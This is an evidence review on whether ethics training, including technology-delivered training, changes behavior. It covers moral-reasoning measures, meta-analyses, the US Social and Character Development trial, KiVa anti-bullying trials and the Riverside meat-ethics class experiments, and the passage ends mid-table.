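# Does Ethics Training Delivered by Technology Change Behavior? The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Moral Mentors

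## What counts as ethics training and what counts as changed behavior

Ethics training is any planned effort to make people act more ethically through teaching, discussion, practice or advice. Schools run character-education programs, universities require courses in research integrity, and employers assign yearly modules on bribery or harassment. Much of this training now reaches people through technology such as online modules, prompts on forms, headsets, games and chatbots. Some researchers propose building AI moral mentors, systems that would talk with a person, usually over a long time. The aim is moral enhancement, meaning a deliberate and lasting improvement in the person's moral judgment or conduct.

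If a student finishes a two-hour online course on academic integrity and scores 95% on the final quiz, the score doesn't show whether the student will now cheat less. The student may have known the rules all along, or may have learned them and still copy a paragraph before a deadline. In *Bridging the Divide*, Stephens (2018) introduces a survey of American secondary students by noting that many students cheat while believing that cheating is wrong. Psychologists call this mismatch the judgment-action gap.

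Rules and penalties don't count as ethics training. Software that catches copied essays may well reduce copying, but it does so by raising the risk of getting caught, whereas a tutorial on paraphrasing works, if at all, through what the student learns. Many programs combine the two, and when cheating falls after a tutorial that also mentions expulsion, it takes a carefully designed study to show whether learning or fear caused the drop. Nudges are a borderline case. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without banning options or changing prices much, such as an honesty pledge at the top of a form. The pledge teaches nothing new, but institutions use it for the same purpose as a course and at a fraction of the cost, so it is useful to compare the two.

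### From knowing to doing

The psychologist James Rest split moral conduct into four processes. As Stephens explains the model, a person must notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judge what ought to be done, feel moved to do it, and carry it through despite temptation and obstacles. Adding knowledge before these four and persistence after them gives six steps, each with its own usual measure.

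| Link | The student in the example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | can state the rule on quoting sources | a quiz |
| Recognition | notices that a half-copied paragraph is a problem | listing the ethical issues in a written or filmed case |
| Judgment | concludes that handing it in would be wrong, and why | a dilemma test |
| Intention | decides to rewrite it | a rating scale ("I intend to…") |
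| A single act | rewrites it that night | a record of the act, such as a text-matching report on the essay |
| Lasting conduct | still writes honest essays the next spring | the same record, months later |

Only the last two rows list behavioral outcomes, meaning things people did that someone recorded without relying on their own reports. The other four list proxy outcomes, which stand in for conduct. A questionnaire asking students how often they cheated last term is also a proxy, even though it looks like a measure of behavior, because it relies on the students with the most to hide to report their own cheating.

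Training can improve one step toward ethical behavior yet change the behavior itself very little. If, for illustration, recognition, judgment, intention and follow-through each went right 80% of the time, independently of one another, all four would go right in 41% of cases (0.8⁴). A course that perfected only judgment would raise this to 51%. By similar reasoning, *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* concludes that judgment and action should correlate positively but weakly.

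The 380 students in Stephens's survey sorted kinds of cheating into matters of personal choice, convention or morality, and reported which kinds they had done. In the best-fitting statistical model, judgment was linked to cheating partly through moral disengagement, the excuses people use to switch off their own standards. In earlier research that Stephens cites, 61% of the undergraduates who admitted cheating blamed other people or the situation. A course that improves judgment but doesn't address these excuses may therefore change behavior less than its quiz scores suggest, although a one-time survey of self-reported cheating cannot show which is cause and which is effect.

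### The Defining Issues Test

Researchers have measured the judgment link mainly with the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which Rest first published in 1974. The test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops from self-interest, through respect for rules and social order, to principles for judging the rules themselves. Kohlberg called the last level postconventional.

*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a revised version of the Defining Issues Test with five stories. One concerns Mustaq Singh, a father in a famine-stricken village who thinks about stealing food from a rich man's hoard. The test taker first marks whether he should take the food, then rates twelve considerations for importance and ranks the top four. One consideration is "Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?" Another is what values will be the basis for social cooperation, a postconventional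 concern. A third, whether "the epitome of eating" can be reconciled with "the culpability of stealing", is nonsense included to detect people who choose items because they sound lofty.

The traditional score, the P score, measures how much weight a respondent gives to postconventional items. Ranking one first earns four points, second three, third two and fourth one, and the scorer multiplies the sum for a story by ten. In an example that Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) give in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, someone whose first and third choices are postconventional scores 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. The decision whether to steal earns no points, because the test scores only reasons.

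DIT scores rise with education. Among the people Rest and colleagues tested, ninth graders averaged 23 on the original version, college seniors 34, and graduate and professional students 54. Critics have long suspected that this rise is partly political. Emler, Resnick and Malone argued in 1983 that differences among adults reflect ideology more than depth of reasoning, and DIT scores typically correlate at .40 to .60 with political attitudes. Rest and colleagues replied that the scores still predict views on civil liberties after they account for religious belief and for whether people call themselves liberal or conservative. That is a fair answer to the charge that the test measures only politics, but it doesn't show whether people with higher scores cheat less.

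It is also possible to score high on the DIT without having a life in which to act on moral judgments. When Tanmay and colleagues gave DIT dilemmas to seven language models in 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, scored in the range of graduate students. This shows that skill at recognizing and ranking good arguments is enough to do well on the test.

### How well scores and intentions predict conduct

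Augusto Blasi posed the modern form of the question in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), a review of research on how moral reasoning relates to delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life conduct. Overall, the studies supported the view that reasoning and action are related, but Blasi said this support needed qualifying in each area.

A later review, *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior* (Wu and Liu, 2014), pooled 50 studies with 16,738 participants. It found a correlation of r = .24 between moral reasoning and ethical behavior, and −.19 between moral reasoning and immoral behavior, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no linear relation. Squaring .24 shows that reasoning accounts for about 6% of the variation in ethical behavior. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people with above-average reasoning will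 also behave better than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The link with immoral behavior was weaker in adults than in children and adolescents, which is a problem for employee training.

Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015), in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, updated Blasi's collection to 151 studies spanning 71 years. They found that moral reasoning correlated above .20 with altruism, real-life behavior and resistance to conformity, but less strongly with honesty, the domain most integrity courses target. They call promoting moral reasoning "a sound strategy" for improving morality.

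Other traits predict moral behavior about as well. Moral identity is the importance a person attaches to being moral. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, found that it correlates at .22 with moral behavior across 111 studies. The correlation was higher in studies that used self-reports for both measures, which is a good reason to prefer recorded conduct. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies of psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness and disregard for others. They found a relation of only .10 between psychopathy and performance on moral-reasoning tasks. People can evidently reason about right and wrong much as others do while caring far less about it.

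The argument fails in moving from these correlations to "a sound strategy." A correlation of .24 among people as researchers found them does not show how a given person's conduct would change if their score rose by ten points. According to Rest and colleagues, education alone accounts for 30% to 50% of the differences in DIT scores in mixed samples, and more schooling also tends to bring more money, steadier work and more to lose from getting caught. Conduct may also influence reasoning, since people who behave badly have a motive to adopt principles that excuse them. And a course may raise scores while bypassing whatever links reasoning to conduct in ordinary life, for instance by teaching students to spot the kind of sentence that ethicists like.

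To find out, researchers have to change the proxy deliberately and then measure behavior. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collects 47 experiments that did this with intentions. Each randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, produced a real difference in intentions, and measured what people did afterwards. The results are given as standardized effect sizes, written d, which are the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average. Intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36, a little over half as much.

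*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) summarizes two later reviews, whose results fall on either side of that one. One covered 11 experiments on exercise, in which intentions shifted by 0.45 but behavior by only 0.15. The other covered 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating, in which the shifts were 0.64 and 0.41. Even these ratios may overstate the effect of intentions. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behavior by 0.20, so some of the change must have had other causes, perhaps greater confidence or better planning.

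There are reasons to expect less behavior change from ethics training than this ratio implies. People who intend to exercise more want the result for themselves, whereas being honest often means giving something up. Conner and Norman report, from a separate set of experiments that changed attitudes, that treatments worked better when they asked people to do more of something than when they asked people to do less, and much of ethics training asks people to refrain. Moral judgment is also one step further from behavior than intention is. In a review of more than 50 programs that Rest and colleagues cite, dilemma discussion raised moral judgment scores on the DIT by an effect size of 0.41, against 0.09 in comparison groups. The same article reports that DIT scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of behavior, but this count of correlations doesn't show how much a 0.41 increase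 would change behavior.

### What a fair test needs

A randomized controlled trial assigns training at random. Students who volunteer for an integrity tutorial probably cheated less to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would make the tutorial look more effective than it is. Random assignment removes that difference, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. This works only if the researchers keep everyone in their assigned group, including those who never opened the module. The average effect on everyone offered the training is called the intention-to-treat effect. It is usually smaller than the effect on people who finished the course, and it is the figure an institution needs when deciding whether to buy the training.

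What the comparison group does matters nearly as much. If it does nothing, any benefit of the training could come from the attention, the break in routine or the mere mention of the topic. An active control gives the comparison group something equally engaging without the ingredient under test, such as a module of the same length on study skills. It also helps against demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly. A student who has just spent an hour on honesty training knows the right answer to "How likely are you to cheat?" Demand effects distort measures of intentions and attitudes more than measures of conduct, especially when people do not know that their conduct is being recorded or when doing right costs them money.

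Journals publish positive findings more readily than null ones, and this publication bias inflates averages across published studies. One remedy is for many laboratories to repeat an experiment under a plan fixed in advance and report the results whatever they are. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) did this for a well-known finding that a moral reminder reduces cheating on a puzzle task. In the main analysis, with 4,674 participants, people who had a chance to cheat claimed slightly more solved puzzles after the reminder than without it, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

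Effect sizes let readers compare results measured in different units, such as a donation in dollars and a test score, but a small effect size can still represent a change in many people's behavior. Suppose 45% of students copy text without a tutorial and 40% copy after one, a difference of 5 percentage points (pp). For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who do it. That is about 0.49 in both groups, and dividing 0.05 by 0.49 gives d = 0.10. The customary benchmarks are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, so this effect is less than small, and a study would need thousands of students to detect it reliably. Yet if a university gave the tutorial to all 20,000 of its students, 1,000 fewer would copy.

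The same 5 pp drop is proportionally larger when the behavior is rare. If copying falls from 10% to 5%, it has halved, and d is 0.19. Many reviewers use another formula based on the odds (the number who copy divided by the number who do not), which gives 0.11 for the earlier example and 0.41 for this one. When a study reports plain percentages, they are the safer guide.

Much of the field falls short of these standards. Millán-Ghisleri and Fuentes (2025), in *Analysis of the conditions and didactic strategies for evaluating ethical learning*, examined 69 studies published between 2018 and 2022, most of them about character education. Of these, 85% had no control group, 66% did not test people both before and after, and 65% relied on self-assessment. Bebeau, in *The defining issues test and the four component model*, had earlier found that most studies of ethics teaching in professional schools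 measured only moral judgment.

Four questions therefore help a great deal in judging any claim that ethics training works. The first is what the trainers taught and how, because a lecture, a rehearsal of a difficult conversation and a one-line reminder affect different steps leading to behavior. The second is whether the researchers measured a quiz score, a judgment, an intention or an action. The third is what they compared the training with, because a large gain over no training can disappear when the comparison group spends an hour on something else. The fourth is how long they tracked participants, because a student who behaves well on the afternoon of the course may not do so when the next deadline arrives.

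## Character education in schools: seven programs tested by the US government

Character education means teaching children values such as honesty, kindness and self-control as part of ordinary schooling. In the early 2000s American schools were choosing among packaged programs with "little scientifically sound information" to go on, according to *Social and Character Development*, a web page from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. To supply that information, the Institute ran the Social and Character Development trial with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2004 to 2007. The training came from teachers rather than software, but few tests have given ethics training a better chance to show an effect on conduct, because the children got up to three years of it from adults they saw every day and the researchers asked several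 different people how those children behaved.

### Seven programs, 84 schools

Seven research teams with federal grants each tested one program. *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* (Sparks, 2010) lists them: the Academic and Behavioral Competencies Program in Buffalo, the Competence Support Program from North Carolina, Love in a Big World, Positive Action, Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies (PATHS), the 4Rs, and Second Step. The programs used different methods. Love in a Big World consisted of 30 weeks of reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty and self-control, along with assemblies and service projects. *Study questions effectiveness of character education* (Heiser, 2010) describes the Buffalo program as relying more on behavior management, with school-wide rules, time-outs, an honor roll for good behavior, social skills training and classes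 for parents. All seven programs had either preliminary evidence of success or a record of use in schools.

Burghardt, Kalb and colleagues (2006) describe the design in *Supporting Statement for Request for OMB Approval of SACD Evaluation*. At each site, the researchers recruited 10 to 18 elementary schools, paired the most similar ones, and randomly chose one school in each pair to receive the program. The other school continued its usual curriculum and activities. The researchers randomized whole schools because the programs aimed to change a school's climate, and because children in one classroom would have picked up what children in other classrooms were learning. They followed children who started third grade in fall 2004 until the end of fifth grade in spring 2007, adding new arrivals and losing those who moved away. About two-thirds of parents consented to their children's participation.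 The final evaluation covered 84 schools in six states and more than 6,000 students.

### What children, parents and teachers reported

Mathematica Policy Research, an outside contractor, compared the schools on 20 outcomes covering social and emotional competence, behavior, academic performance and school climate. The questionnaires appear in *Social and Character Development Multi-site Evaluation* (2004). Children rated statements of belief, such as "It is wrong to hit other people". They also reported whether, in the last two weeks, they had helped someone who was being picked on, hit another child, taken something that wasn't theirs, or copied homework or test answers. Parents and teachers separately rated each child's aggression, conduct problems, responsibility and helpfulness. Principals described what their schools were doing.

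None of these measures is a direct record of conduct, such as an observer's count of shoves on the playground. The adults' ratings are still better than a child's own account, because a teacher has less reason than the child to hide misbehavior. But teachers in the program schools had delivered the lessons and knew what results everyone hoped for, so their ratings should, if anything, have been biased in the programs' favor.

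Even so, the programs did not look good. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) counts how many of the estimated effects were statistically significant. By the usual standard, about 5% of estimates will be significant even if a program has no effect, and the last column below shows how many that would be.

| Comparison | Estimates | Significant | Expected by chance |
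|---|---|---|---|
| All seven programs together, year by year | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Each program separately, year by year | 420 | 16 | 21 |
| Each program separately, growth over three years | 126 | 6 | 6 |
| Boys and girls separately | 54 | 8 | 3 |
| Children grouped by initial risk | 270 | 41 | 14 |

Of the 16 significant year-by-year results for individual programs, nine favored the program and seven favored the control schools. Sparks reports that the programs as a group improved only teachers' sense that students supported them, and that this gain had faded by the third year. Love in a Big World improved children's altruism in its first year. By the third year, that effect had disappeared, and the program's students were less engaged in learning and felt less safe than students in the control schools.

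The subgroup results fit the pattern less well. When Mathematica divided children by their initial risk of behavior problems, it found three times as many significant estimates as chance would produce. The programs may have helped some children and harmed others, or one fluke may have shown up several times because the same children answered related questions year after year. The number of significant results doesn't show whether the programs helped or harmed, and Ruby and Doolittle concluded that the programs had not improved outcomes for specific subgroups.

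The null result is more informative if the trial could have detected small effects. Burghardt and colleagues planned the combined sample to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, which is about the size of a fall in copying from 45% of students to 37%. One test could easily miss a smaller effect, but 60 tests would be unlikely to all miss it. Under the same planning assumptions, if the programs had improved every outcome by only 0.10 standard deviations, at least a third of the 60 combined estimates, or about 20, should have been statistically significant, but only two were.

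The trial is strong evidence about the seven programs as a group but a much weaker test of any single program. The planners calculated that two sites together could reliably detect only an effect size of 0.29 or more, and by the same calculation the limit for one site is about 0.4. The trial is therefore rather weak evidence about whether, for example, PATHS works better than Second Step.

### What the control schools were doing

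The control schools also provided some character education. New York law requires some instruction in civility, citizenship and character in every grade, and Greta Massetti, an investigator on the Buffalo team, told Heiser that schools there used common strategies whether or not they were in the study. One argument is that the trial could therefore hardly have found a difference between the two groups, but Massetti said the researchers had no data to settle whether this explained the result.

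Some figures help to check this, however. Over the three years, according to Sparks, 68% to 72% of teachers in program schools reported using an activity aimed at a character education goal, compared with 20% to 36% in control schools. The gap between the midpoints of those ranges is 42 percentage points. If the benefit to children rises in proportion to the share of teachers who use such activities, and going from no teachers to all of them would improve behavior by 0.24 standard deviations, the trial would have produced a difference of about 0.10. That should have shown up in many of the 60 estimates. Mathematica also found that results were no better in schools that carried out their program more faithfully. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because schools didn't choose their level of effort at random, but it doesn't support the idea that the children simply needed more.

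The results can't rule out one version of the objection. A modest amount of character education might do nearly all the good that such teaching can do, and the control schools might already have been providing it, since every group of schools in the trial did some. The researchers compared a packaged, school-wide program with American elementary schooling as it already was. That comparison is useful to a principal deciding whether to buy the package, which made no detectable difference, but it can't show whether children learn to behave well at school at all.

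Another clue is that the programs added lessons but changed little else. Sparks notes that they did not increase the use of school-wide strategies or change teachers' own habits, such as modeling polite behavior or involving students in decisions. If children learn how to behave mainly by watching how adults treat them, an extra half-hour on responsibility wouldn't change their behavior much.

Several of the investigators objected on other grounds. Mark Greenberg, who studied PATHS, argued that when 80% of students have no behavior problems, averaging over all students hides the benefit to the other 20%. He is right about the arithmetic, since a gain of 0.5 among a fifth of the children and none among the rest averages to 0.10. But Allen Ruby, the report's co-author, replied that the local teams had agreed to the design in advance because they expected an effect on everyone, and that if only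 troubled children benefit, schools should buy a program for troubled children. Ruby's reply seems right, at least as an answer to people selling universal programs.

Brian Flay, who led the Positive Action team and is married to the program's founder, told Sparks that effects take longer to appear in poor, high-risk neighborhoods. He cited lower rates of bullying and substance abuse in eighth grade among students who had remained in the program. But students who stay at one school that long may differ from those who leave, so the comparison needs to account for this.

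The most substantial dissent came from North Carolina, where ten rural schools with 841 children tested a problem-solving curriculum called Making Choices. Fraser and Guo (2011) analyzed this site, which was their own, in *The Effectiveness of Social and Character Development Programs in Elementary Schools*. The schools were randomly assigned, but the two groups of children differed in race, family structure and income, which can easily happen with only ten schools. After adjusting for these differences, Fraser and Guo found better concentration, more helpful behavior and less relational aggression (hurting others through exclusion or gossip), with effects of 0.20 to 0.30. The curriculum may well have worked, but the finding depends on the statistical adjustment, and the effects are smaller than a single site could reliably detect. Also, with seven teams each examining many outcomes, at least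 one team was likely to find a benefit by chance.

### Why reviews of many studies look better

Reviewers who pool many studies reach a more positive conclusion. In *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Character Education Programs*, Brown, McGrath and colleagues (2023) combined 214 studies that compared a program with a control condition, with 307,512 participants in total. They found an average effect of g = 0.24, where g is a version of d that corrects a slight bias in small samples. They also found signs of selective publication. Correcting for it lowered the average effect, but the effect stayed above zero.

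In the preprint *Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes*, Basarkod and Cahill (2024) reviewed only randomized controlled trials and found a larger effect. The 66 trials included 9,978 students, and the average effect in the 45 trials with a control group was g = 0.54. By 2026 the team had expanded the review to 92 trials and 12,693 students in 20 countries, from primary school to university. In *Research shows ethics education teaches kids right from wrong*, Noetel and Basarkod (2026) report that four in five trials showed meaningful gains and that discussion-based programs did better than lectures and readings.

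These averages and the federal trial can't all be accurate estimates of the same effect. A true effect of 0.24 on the outcomes Mathematica measured would have made nearly all of its 60 combined estimates statistically significant. The reviews cover different outcomes and programs and include less trustworthy studies, and one or more of these differences must explain the gap.

The difference in outcomes matters most for the larger figure, because Basarkod and Cahill pooled measures of moral sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character, most of which are proxies for behavior. A class that spends a term discussing dilemmas ought to get better at a dilemma test through practice. Noetel and Basarkod acknowledge that their review "did not measure kids' actual behaviour over the long run", and point out that people with higher moral reasoning are more likely to help others and resist peer pressure.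 That association is real but weak. Even if reasoning caused all of the .24 correlation that Wu and Liu found, a gain of 0.54 standard deviations in reasoning would predict a gain of only 0.13 in behavior (0.54 × 0.24).

*Social and Emotional Learning Programs and Students' Prosocial Behavior* (2026) is a meta-analysis of school programs that teach children to manage emotions and relationships. It looks only at their effect on prosocial behavior, meaning voluntary behavior intended to benefit others. Even so, who reports the behavior matters. In the federal trial, a measure of prosocial behavior could be a teacher's rating of a child or the child's own tick beside "I helped someone who fell down."

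The 92 trials in the expanded review were also small, with an average of 138 students each. If a trial of that size splits its students evenly, only a measured effect of about 0.33 or more will reach statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.10, such a trial will reach significance only if chance more than triples the result, and with publication bias, readers will mostly see the trials where that happened. Small programs can also be more effective, because a researcher who works with three teachers can train each of them personally, whereas the federal trial depended on the regular staff of dozens of schools. In that case, character education could achieve more with personal training than it does when a school district adopts it.

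Brown and colleagues found larger effects for single-session programs than for longer ones, although few of their studies tested such short programs. A single session is unlikely to build more character than a year-long program. More likely, researchers record bigger gains when they teach one narrow lesson and test it immediately than when they run a program for a year and then ask about fighting.

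The last difference is study quality. In *Character Education Research*, an unpublished conference paper, Oldham and McLoughlin (2025) examined 981 articles that use the term "character education". Of the quantitative studies, 72% did not use a valid measure. Of the studies that tested a program, 70% did not assign people at random, only 7% used an active control, and 86% failed to report an effect size, a standard error or both. Oldham and McLoughlin also object that Brown and colleagues defined character education as any program meant to foster positive student development, which included drug abuse prevention. An average across such different programs is weak evidence about honesty lessons in particular. Basarkod's team avoided the worst of these problems by accepting only randomized trials, but a randomized trial that uses a judgment test still doesn't measure conduct.

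The federal trial and the reviews can both be right if ethics teaching improves how students think about moral questions but broad programs run by ordinary schools do little to improve their behavior. The reviews don't show whether a program with a narrower aim would do better.

### KiVa, a program with one target

KiVa, short for the Finnish for "against bullying", is a Finnish program that aims only to reduce bullying. It is based on research on bystanders. Children who bully are often seeking status, and classmates who laugh or merely watch help them get it. If the classmates side with the victim instead, bullying no longer brings status.

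In KiVa, teachers spend about 20 lessons over a school year showing children how to recognize bullying and support its victims, using discussion, role-play and short films. Pupils practice the same material in computer games at school or at home. *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* (Axford, Bjornstad and colleagues, 2020) also describes how staff respond to a confirmed case. A small team meets the victim and the bully separately. The team either confronts the bully or explains that the victim is having a hard time and asks the bully to help. The teacher encourages popular classmates to befriend the victim, and two weeks later the team checks whether the bullying has stopped. KiVa is therefore only partly ethics training. A child who stops because two teachers intervened has responded to authority, and the trials can't separate that effect from the effect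 of the lessons and games.

The first Finnish trial, in 2007 and 2008, included more than 8,000 children in 39 KiVa schools and 39 control schools. Axford and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, with values below 1 meaning lower odds in the KiVa schools. The ratio was 0.68 for being bullied and 0.82 for bullying others. If 18 in every 100 children were bullied in control schools, a ratio of 0.68 would mean about 13 in every 100 in KiVa schools. The effects were slightly stronger when researchers asked classmates who was bullying whom, which is reassuring because those answers don't depend on bullies admitting to it.

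*Understanding the situation of bystanders to inform anti-bullying interventions* reports that children in the KiVa schools at first showed more empathy, stronger attitudes against bullying and more willingness to defend victims, but all three gains had disappeared by the third round of surveys. Yet bullying was still lower at the end of the year. The usual worry about ethics training is the opposite, that it improves attitudes without changing conduct. The result suggests that changed attitudes were not the only thing reducing bullying, and the staff's handling of individual cases is an obvious possible cause.

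When Finland extended KiVa to schools nationwide, a comparison without random assignment found weaker effects, with odds ratios of 0.82 for being bullied and 0.85 for bullying others. Results abroad were less consistent. Axford and colleagues summarize an Italian trial in which, on the same kind of yes-or-no measure, fewer of the younger children were bullied (an odds ratio of 0.52). The older children saw no significant benefit, and neither age group bullied others less.

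Two studies in Wales show why control groups matter. In a pilot with 17 schools and no control group, the share of children who said they were bullied fell from 16% to 9% over a school year, and the share who admitted bullying others fell from 6% to 2%. Axford and colleagues then ran a randomized trial (22 schools and 3,214 pupils, according to *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*) and found no effect. Bullying may have fallen in the pilot because the children grew older, or because the schools that volunteered were already tackling the problem. But the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of victimization, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

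A much larger British trial later found that KiVa reduced bullying. Bowes, Babu and colleagues (2024), in *The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)*, randomized 118 primary schools in England and Wales and analyzed the answers of 11,111 pupils. After a year, 17.7% of pupils in KiVa schools said they were bullied at least two or three times a month, compared with 20.7% in the other schools. The KiVa schools had slightly less bullying at the start, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.87 (plausible range 0.78 to 0.97), or roughly two fewer bullied children per hundred. The program added £20.78 per pupil to schools' normal spending in the first year and £1.65 in each later year, not counting staff time on individual cases. The first-year cost was therefore somewhat over £900 for each child spared regular bullying.

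Bowes and colleagues found no change in the share of pupils who admitted bullying others. Children who bully may underreport it in any school, or the same bullies may have picked on fewer victims. A year of lessons may also have changed how pupils answered the question about being bullied, since they knew their school was running the program. Both results relied on pupils' own reports, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Teachers in the KiVa schools did report fewer problems between pupils, but they had taught the lessons, which may have influenced their reports.

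Only one of these trials tested what the computer games contribute. Gaete, Valenzuela and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of the kiva antibullying program with and without the online game*, randomly divided 39 schools in poor areas of Santiago, Chile, into three groups of 13. One received KiVa with its online game, another received KiVa without it, and the third kept its regular curriculum. Compared with pupils in the control schools, pupils who had KiVa without the game reported less victimization, but those who had it with the game did not. Neither version reduced self-reported bullying. With so few schools, and about a third fewer pupils in the final survey than at the start, the trial is poor evidence that the game did harm, but it gives no sign that the game added anything to what the teachers were already doing.

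## A university class on the ethics of eating meat

Three experiments in southern California tested whether a single class about eating meat changes what college students eat. They used records of lunches paid for by card, which show what each student bought and when. These records are better evidence of behavior than the reports from children, parents and teachers that researchers had to rely on in the school trials.

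*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a study that the three philosophers ran at the University of California, Riverside, on whether a class on the ethics of eating meat changed what students bought. Peter Singer, a famous advocate of vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy much less meat. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had found in earlier research that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors.

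The researchers chose meat partly because it suits an experiment. Californian students disagree about it, and their opinions are probably easy to sway. Most philosophers who write on the subject think that a typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat, so good arguments should lead students to eat less of it, if they have any effect. Meat purchases are also easy to count, whereas no one records students' everyday kindness.

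### One week of class at Riverside

In 2017, four large introductory philosophy courses enrolled 1,332 students, who met weekly in discussion groups of up to 25 led by graduate teaching assistants. For one week, about half of the groups discussed eating meat and the rest discussed giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that modern farming makes animals suffer a great deal and that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify that suffering. They also received a link to an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, which a third later said they had watched to the end. Then they spent 50 minutes discussing the arguments on both sides. The charity groups did the same with an article by Singer, who argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save someone's life.

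The charity groups were an active control, since they spent as much time on an equally demanding moral argument. Assignment was not fully random. In spring, the researchers offered most of the groups in pairs at the same hour and released places a few at a time, so chance largely determined which group a student joined. They couldn't arrange this in fall. Students couldn't know in advance which topic a group would discuss, but the teaching assistants chose their own topics, and everyone who taught the meat groups was a vegetarian.

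Some Riverside students pay for food on campus with their student cards. One company recorded the items in each purchase, and another recorded which student paid. A programmer who didn't know which students were in which group matched the two sets of records by time, place and price, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 2% of the matches were wrong. The matched records covered 13,642 purchases by 495 students. The researchers used search terms such as "chicken" and "hamburger" to identify purchases containing meat, then corrected mistakes such as counting a vegetarian "garden burger" as meat. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, the price of a cheeseburger, because cheaper ones are mostly snacks and drinks. The students didn't know that anyone would look at their receipts, so they had no reason to eat differently to please a researcher.

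In both groups, 51.6% of these larger purchases contained meat before the discussions. Afterwards, the share fell to 45.3% among students who had studied meat and stayed about the same (51.9%) among those who had studied charity. Counting purchases of every size, it fell from 28.1% to 24.8% in the meat groups and rose from 27.9% to 28.7% in the charity groups. Relative to the charity groups, the meat groups' share fell by 6.6 percentage points for larger purchases and 4.1 points for all purchases.

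Schwitzgebel and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 10.2 points for the fall in larger purchases within the meat groups. That interval is too narrow because it treats every purchase as independent, although someone who orders a chicken sandwich on Monday is likely to order another on Thursday. A second analysis that accounts for this implies that the class reduced the meat share from 52% to somewhere between 37% and 51%, so the effect could have been large or very small. Even this analysis doesn't account for differences between teaching assistants, which seem to have mattered. After the class, 59% of one assistant's students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 27% of another's.

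The receipts covered most students for only four to eight weeks after the discussion, and some of the spring students into the next term. The researchers expected the effect to fade but saw no sign that it did. Meat appeared in 47% of the meat groups' larger purchases in the first two weeks and in 45% over the whole period. But with so few purchases, they could easily have missed a gradual return to old habits.

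They had originally planned to measure conduct by giving each student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. Only 373 students used the voucher, and 90% of them bought meat whichever topic they had studied. This null result is weak evidence that the class had no effect. If the class had reduced the odds of buying meat by as much as it did in the receipts, the share of voucher meals with meat would have fallen from 90% to between 87% and 88%, and 373 meals are far too few to detect such a small change.

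Very few students became vegetarians. Of the 133 students who made at least five larger purchases after the discussion, only two had clearly vegetarian receipts, and one of them had bought no meat beforehand either. The drop came from many students buying meat a little less often.

Opinions changed more than purchases did. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. Unless the receipts exaggerate the drop in meat purchases, students who still didn't call eating meat unethical must have cut back too. If only the extra 14% of students had bought less meat, they would have had to cut their meat share from 52% to about 5% to produce the whole drop, and the receipts show almost no students doing that.

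Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest several ways the class could change what students eat without changing their moral judgments. A student might find ham less appealing after reading about pigs. Ordering the vegetarian dish might seem more normal after an hour with a likable teacher who does so every day. A student who already thought eating meat was wrong might finally plan a meatless lunch for the next day.

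### What the film added

The first experiment couldn't show whether the arguments had any effect without the film or without vegetarian teachers. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore ran a second experiment with 730 Riverside students in fall 2019, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time everyone read Rachels and discussed meat. About half first watched the film together in class, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat.

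The film made no detectable difference to what students said. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% with the film and from 37% to 56% without it. At the end of class, the assistants invited students to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Students pledged anonymously by drawing a doodle on a shared sheet after the assistant had left the room. The share who pledged was 36% with the film and 41% without it.

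The purchase data are more compatible with an effect of the film. The researchers compared both groups with 226 students who had taken none of the courses and whose student numbers were next to those of students in the experiment. The table shows the share of purchases containing meat before and after the class.

| Group | All purchases | Purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, discussion and film | 29.6% → 20.9% | 51.4% → 36.7% |
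| Reading and discussion only | 29.8% → 25.1% | 50.0% → 46.8% |
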